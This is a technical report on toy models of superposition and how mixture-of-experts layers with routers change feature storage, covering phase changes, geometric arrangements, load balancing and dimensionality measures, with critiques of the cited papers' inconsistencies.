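# Toy Models of Superposition with Mixture-of-Experts Layers

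## Superposition in a dense toy model, and what a mixture-of-experts layer changes

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that researchers train on artificial data to study how it can store more pieces of information than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard version in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network is dense, meaning that every input passes through the same hidden layer. Many large language models now use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small subnetworks and send each input through only a few of them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) rebuilt the toy model with this design in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* to find out whether the same rules of storage hold.

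The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. The basic unit is the feature, an independent property of the input, such as a curve at some point in an image or a reference to a particular person in a sentence. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and that the activity for a given input is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. In language models, these directions seem to line up with single neurons only rarely, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

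One explanation is that networks hold more features than they have neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues cared about this partly for safety reasons. A complete list of a model's features would help show that it will never deceive its users, but overlapping directions make that list hard to compile. Nobody knows the true list for a real network. A toy model avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

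### The dense toy model

The input is a vector x with n coordinates, each of which is one feature. Independently of the others, each coordinate is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature density, p = 1 − S, is the share of inputs in which the feature appears. High sparsity is realistic. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head. Each feature also has an importance I, the weight given to errors on that feature in training.

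The network compresses x into a hidden vector h = Wx, which has only m coordinates, fewer than n. It then tries to rebuild x:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights with m rows and n columns, b is a list of n biases, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, a squared error weighted by importance:

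L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the hidden space. The same matrix does the compressing and the rebuilding, so the output for feature i works out as

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The term with xᵢ is the signal. If Wᵢ has length 1, the feature comes through at full strength, and if it has length 0 the network does not store the feature at all. The sum over the other features is interference, the error that active features cause in the readout of feature i because their directions overlap with its own. Directions at right angles have a dot product of zero and do not interfere. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. With more features than that, some must go unstored or some directions must overlap, and superposition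 is the name for the overlapping case.

Without the ReLU, overlapping never pays. For a closely related linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on learning dynamics to show that the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network stores more features, which is the benefit of storing them. The right-hand sum grows with every overlap between features, positive or negative. The best linear solution keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis does.

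The ReLU changes the second sum. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once. When features are sparse, the inputs with no active feature or just one dominate. Inputs with no active feature only penalise positive biases. For inputs in which a single feature is active at full strength, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

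Suppose feature i is active, feature j is not, and their directions have a negative dot product. The raw output for j is then negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, the correct value. Negative interference therefore causes no error when only one feature is active. Positive interference does cause error, although a small negative bias can push a weak positive output below zero, where the ReLU removes it too. Negative interference causes error when both features are active, because each then subtracts from the other's output. Two given features are both active with probability p², which becomes very small as features become sparse.

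Trained networks followed this logic. When five features of unequal importance were dense (S = 0), a network with two hidden dimensions stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A larger network with twenty features and five hidden dimensions behaved similarly, with the less important features going into superposition before the most important ones.

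In experiments of this kind, too little training can make features appear to share dimensions when they don't need to. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a replication with 20 hidden dimensions in which this happened at high sparsity, even though there were enough dimensions for every feature. A very sparse feature appears in few batches, so its weights receive few useful updates, and 1,500 training steps were not enough. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

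### Two features in one dimension

The smallest model with more features than hidden dimensions has two features and one hidden dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. Let the importances be 1 and r, and let both features have density p. Elhage and colleagues compare three natural settings: W = [1, 0], which drops the second feature; W = [0, 1], which drops the first; and W = [1, −1], which stores both in opposite directions as an antipodal pair. They give closed-form losses for these settings in an accompanying notebook, but the versions below were derived for this report.

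Take W = [1, 0] first. Feature 1 comes through perfectly. The output for feature 2 can only be a constant, which the bias supplies, and the best constant is the feature's average value, p/2. The remaining squared error is the feature's variance. Since the average of its square is p/3, the loss is

r(p/3 − p²/4)

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) derives a more general formula for the loss from an unstored feature of any average strength, and this formula reduces to the same expression.

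With the antipodal pair and zero biases, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, both correct. If x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, then h = 0.4 and the outputs are 0.4 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. In general the error on both outputs equals the smaller of the two values. For two independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average square of the smaller one is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², and no other case produces any error, so the loss is

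(1 + r)p²/6

The cost of dropping a feature grows roughly in proportion to p when p is small, and the cost of sharing grows with p². However unimportant the second feature may be, there is some level of sparsity beyond which sharing is cheaper. For two equally important features (r = 1) the figures are:

| Density p | Sparsity S | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss of the antipodal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
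| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Setting the two losses equal gives the density at which they cross:

p = 4r/(2 + 5r)

For r = 1, the crossing is at p = 4/7. For r = 0.1 it is at 0.16, so a feature with a tenth of the importance of its neighbour gets a share of the dimension only when both are absent from at least 84% of inputs. If r is greater than 1, the first feature is the one to drop, and the crossing moves to p = 4/(5 + 2r). Sharing is therefore the better option over the widest range of p when the two features are equally important, and that range narrows as their importance becomes more unequal in either direction.

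Just below p = 4/7, with equal importances, the best of the three settings is W = [1, −1] with zero biases. Just above it, one of the best settings is W = [1, 0] with a bias of about 0.29 on the second output. The second weight jumps from −1 to 0. The lowest achievable loss does not jump, since both settings have a loss of 0.109 at that density, but its slope changes abruptly from 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call this kind of change first-order. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely to mean a discontinuous change. In physics the term strictly applies to systems in the limit of infinite size, whereas this network has only two features.

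A phase diagram maps the outcome for each pair of sparsity and importance. To draw one from experiments, Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 0.01 to 1. They trained ten networks at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The diagram showed the same three regions as the calculation: the feature is absent, shares the dimension, or occupies it alone. They found similar regions with three features in two dimensions.

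This calculation compares only a few fixed settings, with none between −1 and 0, so it would show a jump even if trained networks changed gradually. Evidence of a sharp change therefore has to come from the trained networks. The true boundary also does not lie exactly at 4/7, because a real network can adjust its weights and biases freely. At p = 0.5, for example, a small positive bias of about 0.08 on both outputs offsets some of the error when the features coincide, lowering the antipodal loss from 0.083 to about 0.077 (also worked out here).

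*Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a tutorial notebook on the two-feature case, gives some of this evidence. At 80% sparsity, where at least one of the two features is zero in 96% of inputs, the notebook reports weights of opposite sign, such as [1, −1] or [0.7, −0.7]. With dense data, the same network learns a solution like that of a linear model. The weights [0.7, −0.7] are not among the three idealised settings. Unless the biases compensate, they would return a lone feature at about half its true value, so individual training runs can evidently stop between those settings.

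### The shapes that equal features form

With more features and more dimensions, sharing can take many forms. Elhage and colleagues studied these in a network with 400 features of equal importance and 30 hidden dimensions. To describe how much room one feature gets, they defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. An unstored feature scores 0, and a feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In an antipodal pair, the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature scores 1/2.

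One might expect these scores to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Instead they gathered at a handful of fractions, and each fraction matched a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature | Dot products between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | all −1/3 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | all −1/2 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
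| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | mixed signs |

The fractions follow from the angles. In a triangle, each direction is 120° from the other two, so the dot products are −1/2, the denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, and the score is 2/3.

Antipodal pairs persisted over a particularly wide range of sparsity, and the signs in the table suggest why. Like antipodal pairs, triangles and tetrahedra have only negative overlaps, which add no loss when only one feature is active, but they fit fewer features into each dimension. Pentagons fit more, though some of their overlaps are positive, and the network must suppress these with negative biases. By a standard result in linear algebra, a space of m dimensions has room for at most 2m directions with no positive overlap between any two of them, and antipodal pairs reach that limit.

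Larger arrangements often break up into these smaller ones. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair along the axis perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle scores 2/3, each feature in the pair scores 1/2, and neither group interferes with the other. The five scores add up to 3, the number of dimensions, as they generally do when features fill the space efficiently. Elhage and colleagues were wary of how neat this looked and thought that at least part of it was probably specific to their toy model.

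Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) put some of this geometry on a firmer basis in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They took the extreme case in which every input has exactly one active feature and derived an exact formula for the loss. With two hidden dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero and training can settle or linger. For six features, a pentagon that leaves one feature out has a loss of 0.069, and a hexagon has a loss of 0.048. Training runs typically sit on a plateau near one arrangement and then drop suddenly to a better one. These jumps happen within a single run on fixed data, whereas the phase change in the two-feature model is a jump in the best final solution as the data change.

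Jumps of that second kind also occur between geometric arrangements of features. Elhage and colleagues took five features in two dimensions, each with a density of 0.05, and made one of them progressively rarer. At first the pentagon distorted slightly, as the rare feature's neighbours moved closer to it. Once the feature was about two and a half times rarer than the others, two antipodal pairs replaced the pentagon, and the rare feature was no longer represented. The loss curves of the two arrangements cross at that point, as in the smallest case. Correlations between features also affect the geometry. Features that tend to appear together end up at right angles when there is room, while features that never appear together tend to end up opposite each other, where their interference is harmless.

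At a much larger scale, the transition is smoother in aggregate. Guo and colleagues trained the same dense model on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active in each input, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. Some had directions of substantial length, and the rest had almost none. As the hidden layer widened, the share of stored features rose steadily to 100%. The width at which all features are stored grows roughly as a log(n/a), where a is the average number of active features. Guo and colleagues call this a continuous phase transition. Before the transition, each feature is still more or less either stored or not stored, while the number of stored features changes gradually. How sharp the change looks in a toy model therefore depends partly on the model's size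 and on which quantity is plotted.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Language models mostly use the transformer architecture, in which each layer contains a feed-forward block, a small network that processes every token (a word or part of a word) separately. In a mixture-of-experts layer, as Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, E parallel blocks take the place of the single one. These are the experts. A router gives each expert a score for the token at hand, and only the k experts with the highest scores process it, a rule known as top-k. If z is the vector for the token, the output of the layer is

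y = Σₑ gₑ(z) fₑ(z)

where the sum runs over the k selected experts, fₑ(z) is the output of expert e, and gₑ(z) is the weight that the router gives it. The router itself is usually very simple. In current open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) it is normally a single learned linear map from the token's vector to one score per expert, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). Experts outside the top k do not run at all and contribute nothing to the output.

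Mixture-of-experts layers are attractive because they let a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. A model's total parameters are all the weights it contains, and its active parameters are those used to process a given token. Computation depends mostly on the active ones. One of the small models that Jha and colleagues trained had 64 experts per layer, each a quarter the size of an ordinary block, with four active at a time. It had 244 million parameters in total but used only 80 million per token. The gap is much wider in frontier-scale models. DeepSeek (2026) reports 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which combines routed experts with shared ones that process every token. The model card of *Kimi K3*, another open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with 896 experts of which the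 router selects 16 per token. The ratio k/E, about 1.8% in Kimi K3, sets what Chaudhari and colleagues call network sparsity, with a lower ratio meaning a sparser network. Network sparsity is a property of the architecture and is unrelated to how often a feature is zero in the data.

In the dense toy model, all features share one hidden space, so any two of them can interfere. A mixture-of-experts layer divides that space among its experts. If only one expert runs at a time, features stored in different experts cannot interfere, which seems to be a reason to expect less superposition, as Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022. But an expert can reconstruct only the features it stores, so a feature that appears in inputs sent to several experts needs a direction in each of them, or the output will sometimes miss it. The router also matters because it decides which inputs reach each expert,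 and so can change how often two features occur together there. The balance in the two-feature calculation depended on that frequency. The dense results alone are not enough to predict how many features each expert will store once the hidden space is divided, or whether the choice between dropping and sharing a feature will still change at a sharp boundary.

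## How the mixture-of-experts toy model is built and trained

Chaudhari and colleagues kept the task of the dense toy model but divided its hidden layer among several experts and added a router.

### From input to reconstruction

The data are almost the same as before. In the models with 20 features, importance usually falls by 30% from each feature to the next. The main comparison uses 100 equally important features.

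In the phase-diagram experiments, only the last feature differs from the rest, by a factor r between 0.1 and 3. Elhage and colleagues applied such a factor to the feature's error in the loss, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues describe multiplying the feature's value by r. These methods are not equivalent, because tripling a feature's values makes the squared error from dropping it nine times larger and also increases the interference it causes and its influence on the router. If the code follows the description, the importance axes of the two papers' phase diagrams do not match.

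The router is a matrix Wʳ with one row of n weights for each expert. Multiplying a row by x gives that expert's score, sₑ, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

gₑ = exp(sₑ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The k experts with the largest shares process the input. The model then rescales their shares so that these alone add up to 1:

wₑ = gₑ / (sum of g over the k selected experts)

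Each expert is a small copy of the dense toy model, with its own m × n matrix Wᵉ and its own list bᵉ of n biases. It compresses the input to m numbers and tries to rebuild all n features from them:

x′ᵉ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉx + bᵉ)

The model's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' reconstructions, x′ = Σₑ wₑx′ᵉ. The main part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, as in the dense model. Elhage and colleagues used the same matrix to compress and reconstruct the input to make clear which direction represents each feature. In the mixture-of-experts model, a feature can have a different direction in every expert, or have a direction in only some experts.

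### One input, step by step

Suppose there are four equally important features and two experts with one hidden dimension each, and k = 1. All biases are zero, and the weights (invented for this example) are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Router row for expert 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Router row for expert 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

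Each expert stores one antipodal pair. Take the input x = (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0), in which features 1 and 3 are active.

1. The router gives expert 1 a score of 0.8 and expert 2 a score of 0.3. The softmax shares are 0.62 and 0.38.
2. Only expert 1 runs, and its weight rises from 0.62 to 1.
3. Expert 1 compresses the input to the single number 0.8. Multiplying back gives (0.8, −0.8, 0, 0), and the ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0, 0, 0).
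4. Feature 1 is correct and feature 3 is missing, so the loss is 0.3² = 0.09.

Expert 2 would have returned feature 3 perfectly, but it did not run. If features 1 and 2 are active instead, with values 0.8 and 0.3, expert 1 runs again and returns each feature with an error of 0.3, as a dense model would for an antipodal pair. The loss is 0.18. Storing two features in different experts prevents this interference, but one of them may be lost when both are active.

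Running both experts (k = 2) on the first input raises the loss to 0.126. The weights stay at 0.62 and 0.38, and the output is about (0.50, 0, 0.11, 0). Because the weights add up to 1, the output is a weighted average of the experts' reconstructions, and an expert that does not store a feature lowers that feature's value in the output. If two experts have equal weights and only one stores the feature, that expert has to return double the true value, so the squared length of the feature's direction must be 2 instead of 1.

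### What the router learns from

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The router's weights determine both which experts run and the values of wₑ. The choice of experts provides no usable gradient, because a tiny change in the router either leaves the choice the same or changes it abruptly. The gradient therefore has to come through wₑ. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) trained their router this way in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* and noted that it works if k is greater than 1.

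When k = 1, the rescaled weight is a share divided by itself, so it is always 1. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* that such a weight passes no gradient to the router. To avoid this, they use an approximation that makes a hard choice when computing the output but uses the softmax shares when computing gradients. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) also sent each token to a single expert, but they multiplied that expert's output by the original share (0.62 in the example above), which depends on the router's weights.

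Some models select the experts first, then apply the softmax to only the selected scores. This makes no difference here, since *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) proves that the result is identical to rescaled shares. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) accordingly restricts that ordering to k > 1, and *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) reports switching to softmax before selection for its k = 1 model to preserve the gradient.

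Chaudhari and colleagues describe rescaled weights and use k = 1 in many of their experiments. If their code follows that description, reconstruction error never trains the router in those experiments. With no other term in the loss, the router keeps its random starting weights, and the experts adapt to whatever inputs it sends them. In the main comparison, this would apply to the model with four experts (k = 1) but not to those with ten (k = 2) or twenty (k = 5). Some of the difference between these models could then come from whether the router learns.

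### Expert collapse and the balancing term

Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to send every input to the same few experts. Those experts trained faster, which made the router choose them even more often. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) distinguishes this problem, called expert collapse, from a hardware problem in which uneven loads leave some devices waiting for others. Only collapse matters in a toy model. When He and colleagues trained language models without any balancing, some experts went dead and the training loss levelled off early.

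The feedback loop that Shazeer and colleagues describe cannot occur with k = 1 and rescaled weights, because the router does not learn which expert does best. But an unlucky starting point can have the same result, because an expert that receives no inputs does not train. Chaudhari and colleagues compared three small models, and the one that sent all inputs to a single expert had the highest loss.

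The usual remedy is an extra term in the loss. In the form that Fedus and colleagues gave it, with N experts, the term is

α N Σₑ fₑPₑ

Here fₑ is the fraction of inputs in the batch that go to expert e, and Pₑ is the softmax share the router gives that expert, averaged over the batch. With even routing, both are 1/N for every expert, and the term equals α. Multiplying by N keeps this value the same for any number of experts. Suppose one of two experts receives 90% of the inputs and has an average share of 0.7. With α = 0.01, the term is then 0.01 × 2 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.0132.

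The fractions fₑ come from hard choices and have no gradient, so training acts only on the shares Pₑ. It lowers the shares of crowded experts more strongly until some of their inputs switch to other experts. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main task. He and colleagues got their best results between 0.001 and 0.01.

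In a toy model with k = 1 and rescaled weights, reconstruction error trains only the experts, and the balancing term trains only the router. The router therefore learns to spread inputs evenly, but not to send a feature to an expert that stores it well. Reconstruction error can still influence the routing, because Chaudhari and colleagues trained ten models for each point of the phase diagrams and kept the one with the lowest loss. This favours runs whose random starting weights happened to divide the inputs well.

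Very sparse data could cause a further problem in the smallest models (also worked out here). When no feature is active, all experts score zero and tie. With two features at 90% sparsity, this happens for 81% of inputs. If the code always breaks ties in favour of the same expert, that expert receives all the empty inputs, and the balancing term pushes the other inputs away from it. The other expert would then process nearly all the remaining inputs, much as a dense model would. With 100 features at 90% sparsity, empty inputs are so rare that this does not matter.

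Balancing also has side effects in language models. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compares a training run that uses the balancing loss with one that instead adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score. The balancing loss made the router's weight vectors for different experts nearly three times more similar to each other. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the bias method raises the scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones without sending a balancing gradient to the router.

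Chaudhari and colleagues contradict themselves about which toy models used the balancing term. In the setup of the revised paper, they write that the superposition measurements in Section 4 include the term, but also that these measurements omit it. They write that the phase-diagram experiments use it, but state in the limitations that there was no balancing loss. In a differently organised version of the paper, they report that they used balancing for the phase diagrams but not for the superposition measurements. This is the most plausible reading, and their published code should allow others to check it.

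Even when inputs are split evenly among the experts, each expert gets less training data than a dense model. An expert receives on average only a fraction k/E of each batch, which Shazeer and colleagues call the shrinking batch problem. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, a feature with a density of 0.01 appears about ten times. With one of four experts active, each expert receives two or three of those inputs on average. At high sparsity, a replication of the dense model needed 8,000 training steps instead of 1,500. This suggests that the reduced data could matter, because undertrained experts may store features differently from fully trained ones.

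### Equal total or equal active dimensions

A mixture-of-experts model can reasonably be matched to a dense one by its total number of hidden dimensions, E × m, or by the number active for each input, k × m. Chaudhari and colleagues matched the total number to measure superposition and the active number for the phase diagrams. The table shows the largest number of experts for each phase-diagram setup.

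| Experiment | Features | Dense dimensions | Experts | Total dimensions | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lengths and overlaps | 20 | 6 | 3 with m = 2, k = 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Features per dimension | 100 | 20 | 4 with m = 5, k = 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Features per dimension | 100 | 20 | 10 with m = 2, k = 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Features per dimension | 100 | 20 | 20 with m = 1, k = 5 | 20 | 5 |
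| Phase diagrams | 2 | 1 | 2 with m = 1, k = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Phase diagrams | 3 | 1 | 3 with m = 1, k = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Phase diagrams | 3 | 2 | 3 with m = 2, k = 1 | 6 | 2 |

With equal totals, the dense and mixture-of-experts models have the same room to store features. The dense model can use all of it for every input, but the mixture-of-experts models in the main comparison use only a fifth or a quarter, so their reconstruction error should be higher.

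With equal active dimensions, each input passes through the same number of dimensions in both models, but the mixture-of-experts model has more dimensions in total. Two one-dimensional experts could each represent one feature, while a one-dimensional dense model has to fit both features into its single dimension or drop one. Less superposition in the phase diagrams could therefore come from the extra dimensions as well as from routing. Matching active dimensions is closer to how engineers usually judge these layers. Fedus and colleagues, for example, matched their models to a dense one by computation per token and let the number of parameters grow.

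### Counting the parameters

Chaudhari and colleagues describe the models in their main comparison as having equal total parameters. This holds only for the experts' weight matrices. Each expert also has its own bias for every feature, and the router has a weight for every pair of feature and expert. The full counts for 100 features, worked out here, are:

| Model | Weights in W | Biases | Router weights | Total |
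|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, m = 20 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 4 experts, m = 5 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 | 2,800 |
| 10 experts, m = 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 20 experts, m = 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The model with twenty experts has almost three times as many parameters as the dense one. The extra parameters do not add hidden dimensions, but they can still reduce the error. For instance, an expert that does not store a feature can use its bias to output that feature's average over the inputs the expert receives, while a dense model uses a single average over all inputs. Since the number of parameters increases with the number of experts, any trend across these models could be partly due to the extra parameters.

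### The router sees every feature

The router takes the uncompressed input x and has a separate weight for each feature, so it can respond to one feature without interference from the others. No part of the dense model after its hidden layer can do this.

The output also receives information about the input through the router's decisions, which a count of hidden dimensions leaves out. With five of twenty experts active, there are 15,504 possible selections. The five weights wₑ add further information. Because they sum to 1, four of them can vary freely, so the output depends on four continuous numbers from the router as well as the five hidden values that the experts compute.

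Chaudhari and colleagues give a theoretical construction that relies on this access. It assumes that at most *a* features are active together and that each expert has at least *a* dimensions. Every possible set of *a* features has its own expert, which stores them at right angles to one another. If the router always picks an expert whose set contains all the active features, the reconstruction is perfect and no expert needs superposition.

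The toy model's linear router can choose an expert that covers all the active features (worked out here). Each expert's row of router weights needs a 1 for every feature in its set and a 0 for the rest, so its score is the sum of the active values that it can store. An expert that covers all the active features therefore always gets the highest score. But for 100 features with up to five active, this construction needs about 75 million experts. It also needs a router that receives each feature separately, whereas the router in a language model receives a vector in which features may already overlap.

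## Measuring how many features an expert holds

Chaudhari and colleagues inspect each expert's weights after training to see what it stores. Most of their measures come from the dense toy model and work well for one expert at a time. A single figure for the whole model is harder to get because several experts can store the same feature and the router's weights affect how long a feature's direction has to be.

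### Measures for a single expert

The simplest measure is the norm, or length, of a feature's weight vector, ‖Wᵢᵉ‖. As in the dense model, it is 0 for a feature that isn't stored and about 1 for one that is fully stored. Biases shift these values a little. In the pentagon, for example, Elhage and colleagues found that the weights adjust to compensate for the negative biases, which moves the feature vectors off the unit circle.

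The interference matrix, (Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉ, has a row and a column for every feature. Its diagonal entries are the squared norms of the feature directions, and its other entries are the dot products between different directions. If the features form groups that do not interfere with each other, the matrix consists of separate blocks. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that these blocks are visible only when the features in each group are listed together.

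The superposition score condenses one row of this matrix into a number:

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢᵉ·Wⱼᵉ)²

The score for feature i is the sum of the squared projections of every other feature's vector onto feature i's direction. A score of 0 means that no other feature overlaps with feature i. A score of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate feature i's direction as strongly as feature i itself can.

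Feature dimensionality, Dᵢᵉ, has the same formula as in the dense model. Its denominator equals the squared norm plus the superposition score. Here are the measures for an invented expert with two hidden dimensions:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Squared norm | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Superposition score | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | undefined |
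| Dimensionality | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Feature 1 has a dimension to itself. Features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions, and their dot product, −0.5, is the only nonzero off-diagonal value in the interference matrix. The weaker feature has the higher score because its partner's vector is longer. If both vectors had length 1, they would form an antipodal pair, and each would have a score of 1 and a dimensionality of 1/2.

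Chaudhari and colleagues define the score inconsistently. In one figure caption, the sum includes feature i itself, which would add 1 to the score of every fully stored feature. The formula for their phase diagrams excludes feature i.

Squaring also hides the sign of an overlap. In one dimension, W = [1, −1] and W = [1, 1] give identical scores and dimensionalities. The first is an antipodal pair, which the ReLU can separate. The second gives a hidden value of x₁ + x₂, which doesn't show which feature was active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition as requiring both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to within a chosen error.

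### The limit on total dimensionality

Feature dimensionality also goes by the name of capacity, which Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, write as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Multiplying the top and bottom of the earlier formula for Dᵢ by ‖Wᵢ‖² gives the same expression. Scherlis and colleagues use capacity to work out which features a network should store, and prove that the capacities of all the features in a layer add up to at most m, the layer's number of dimensions.

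The proof is short. Call the interference matrix G, so that Cᵢ = Gᵢᵢ² / Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ².

1. Rescale each row of G to length 1. Cᵢ is then the square of the i-th entry in row i.
2. G is built from a matrix with m rows, so its own rows all lie in a subspace with at most m dimensions.
3. For a vector of length 1 in that subspace, the i-th entry cannot exceed the length of the i-th coordinate axis's projection onto the subspace.
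4. The squared lengths of these projections, added over all the axes, equal the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

The total reaches m when the features fall into groups at right angles to each other and each group spreads evenly over its own space. Antipodal pairs and triangles are examples of such groups. The total falls short for two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60°, which each have a dimensionality of 0.8, giving 1.6 out of 2.

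Chaudhari and colleagues report totals close to m for their dense models and close to E × m for their mixture-of-experts models, and conclude that both pack features equally efficiently. But these totals don't show which kind of model has more superposition. For example, five features at right angles in five dimensions have a total of 5, and so do ten features in five antipodal pairs.

By this report's own calculation, the total dimensionality can be near its limit without training. In an expert with one hidden dimension, each feature's dimensionality is its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights, so the total is exactly 1 unless all the weights are zero. The model with twenty such experts therefore always has a total of 20. For random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, a layer with n features and m hidden dimensions has an average total of nm/(n + m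 − 1). With 100 features, this gives 16.8 for the dense model with 20 dimensions and, summed across experts, 19.2 for four experts and 19.8 for ten.

Dimensionality does not change when every weight in an expert shrinks by the same factor, so an expert that reconstructs almost nothing can still have a high total. It also describes the readout before the ReLU. Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, it is the squared correlation between a feature and its linear readout. A ReLU can recover more of the feature, so a dimensionality of 1/2 does not mean that half the feature is lost. Shi and colleagues consider an antipodal pair of features that are either on or off. The best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, but a ReLU decoder explains 89% if each feature is on in 10% of inputs.

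Using Wᵢ instead of the rescaled vector Ŵᵢ in the formula changes the result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* prints the formula with Wᵢ and reports dimensionalities of about 0.08 for 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99% sparsity, where the average squared norm was 1.40. If the code follows the printed formula, the correct dimensionality is about 0.11, and the total is about 18 instead of 13 (calculated here). The network would then be using nearly all of its 20 dimensions rather than about two-thirds of them.

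### Turning squared norms into a count

Elhage and colleagues estimate how many features a dense network stores by adding up the squares of all its weights. This sum, the squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F, is also the sum of the features' squared norms. If each squared norm is close to 1 or 0, the sum is roughly the number of stored features, and dividing it by the number of dimensions, m, gives the features per dimension. In five dimensions, five features at right angles give a value of 1 and five antipodal pairs give 2, so this measure distinguishes the two cases that total dimensionality cannot.

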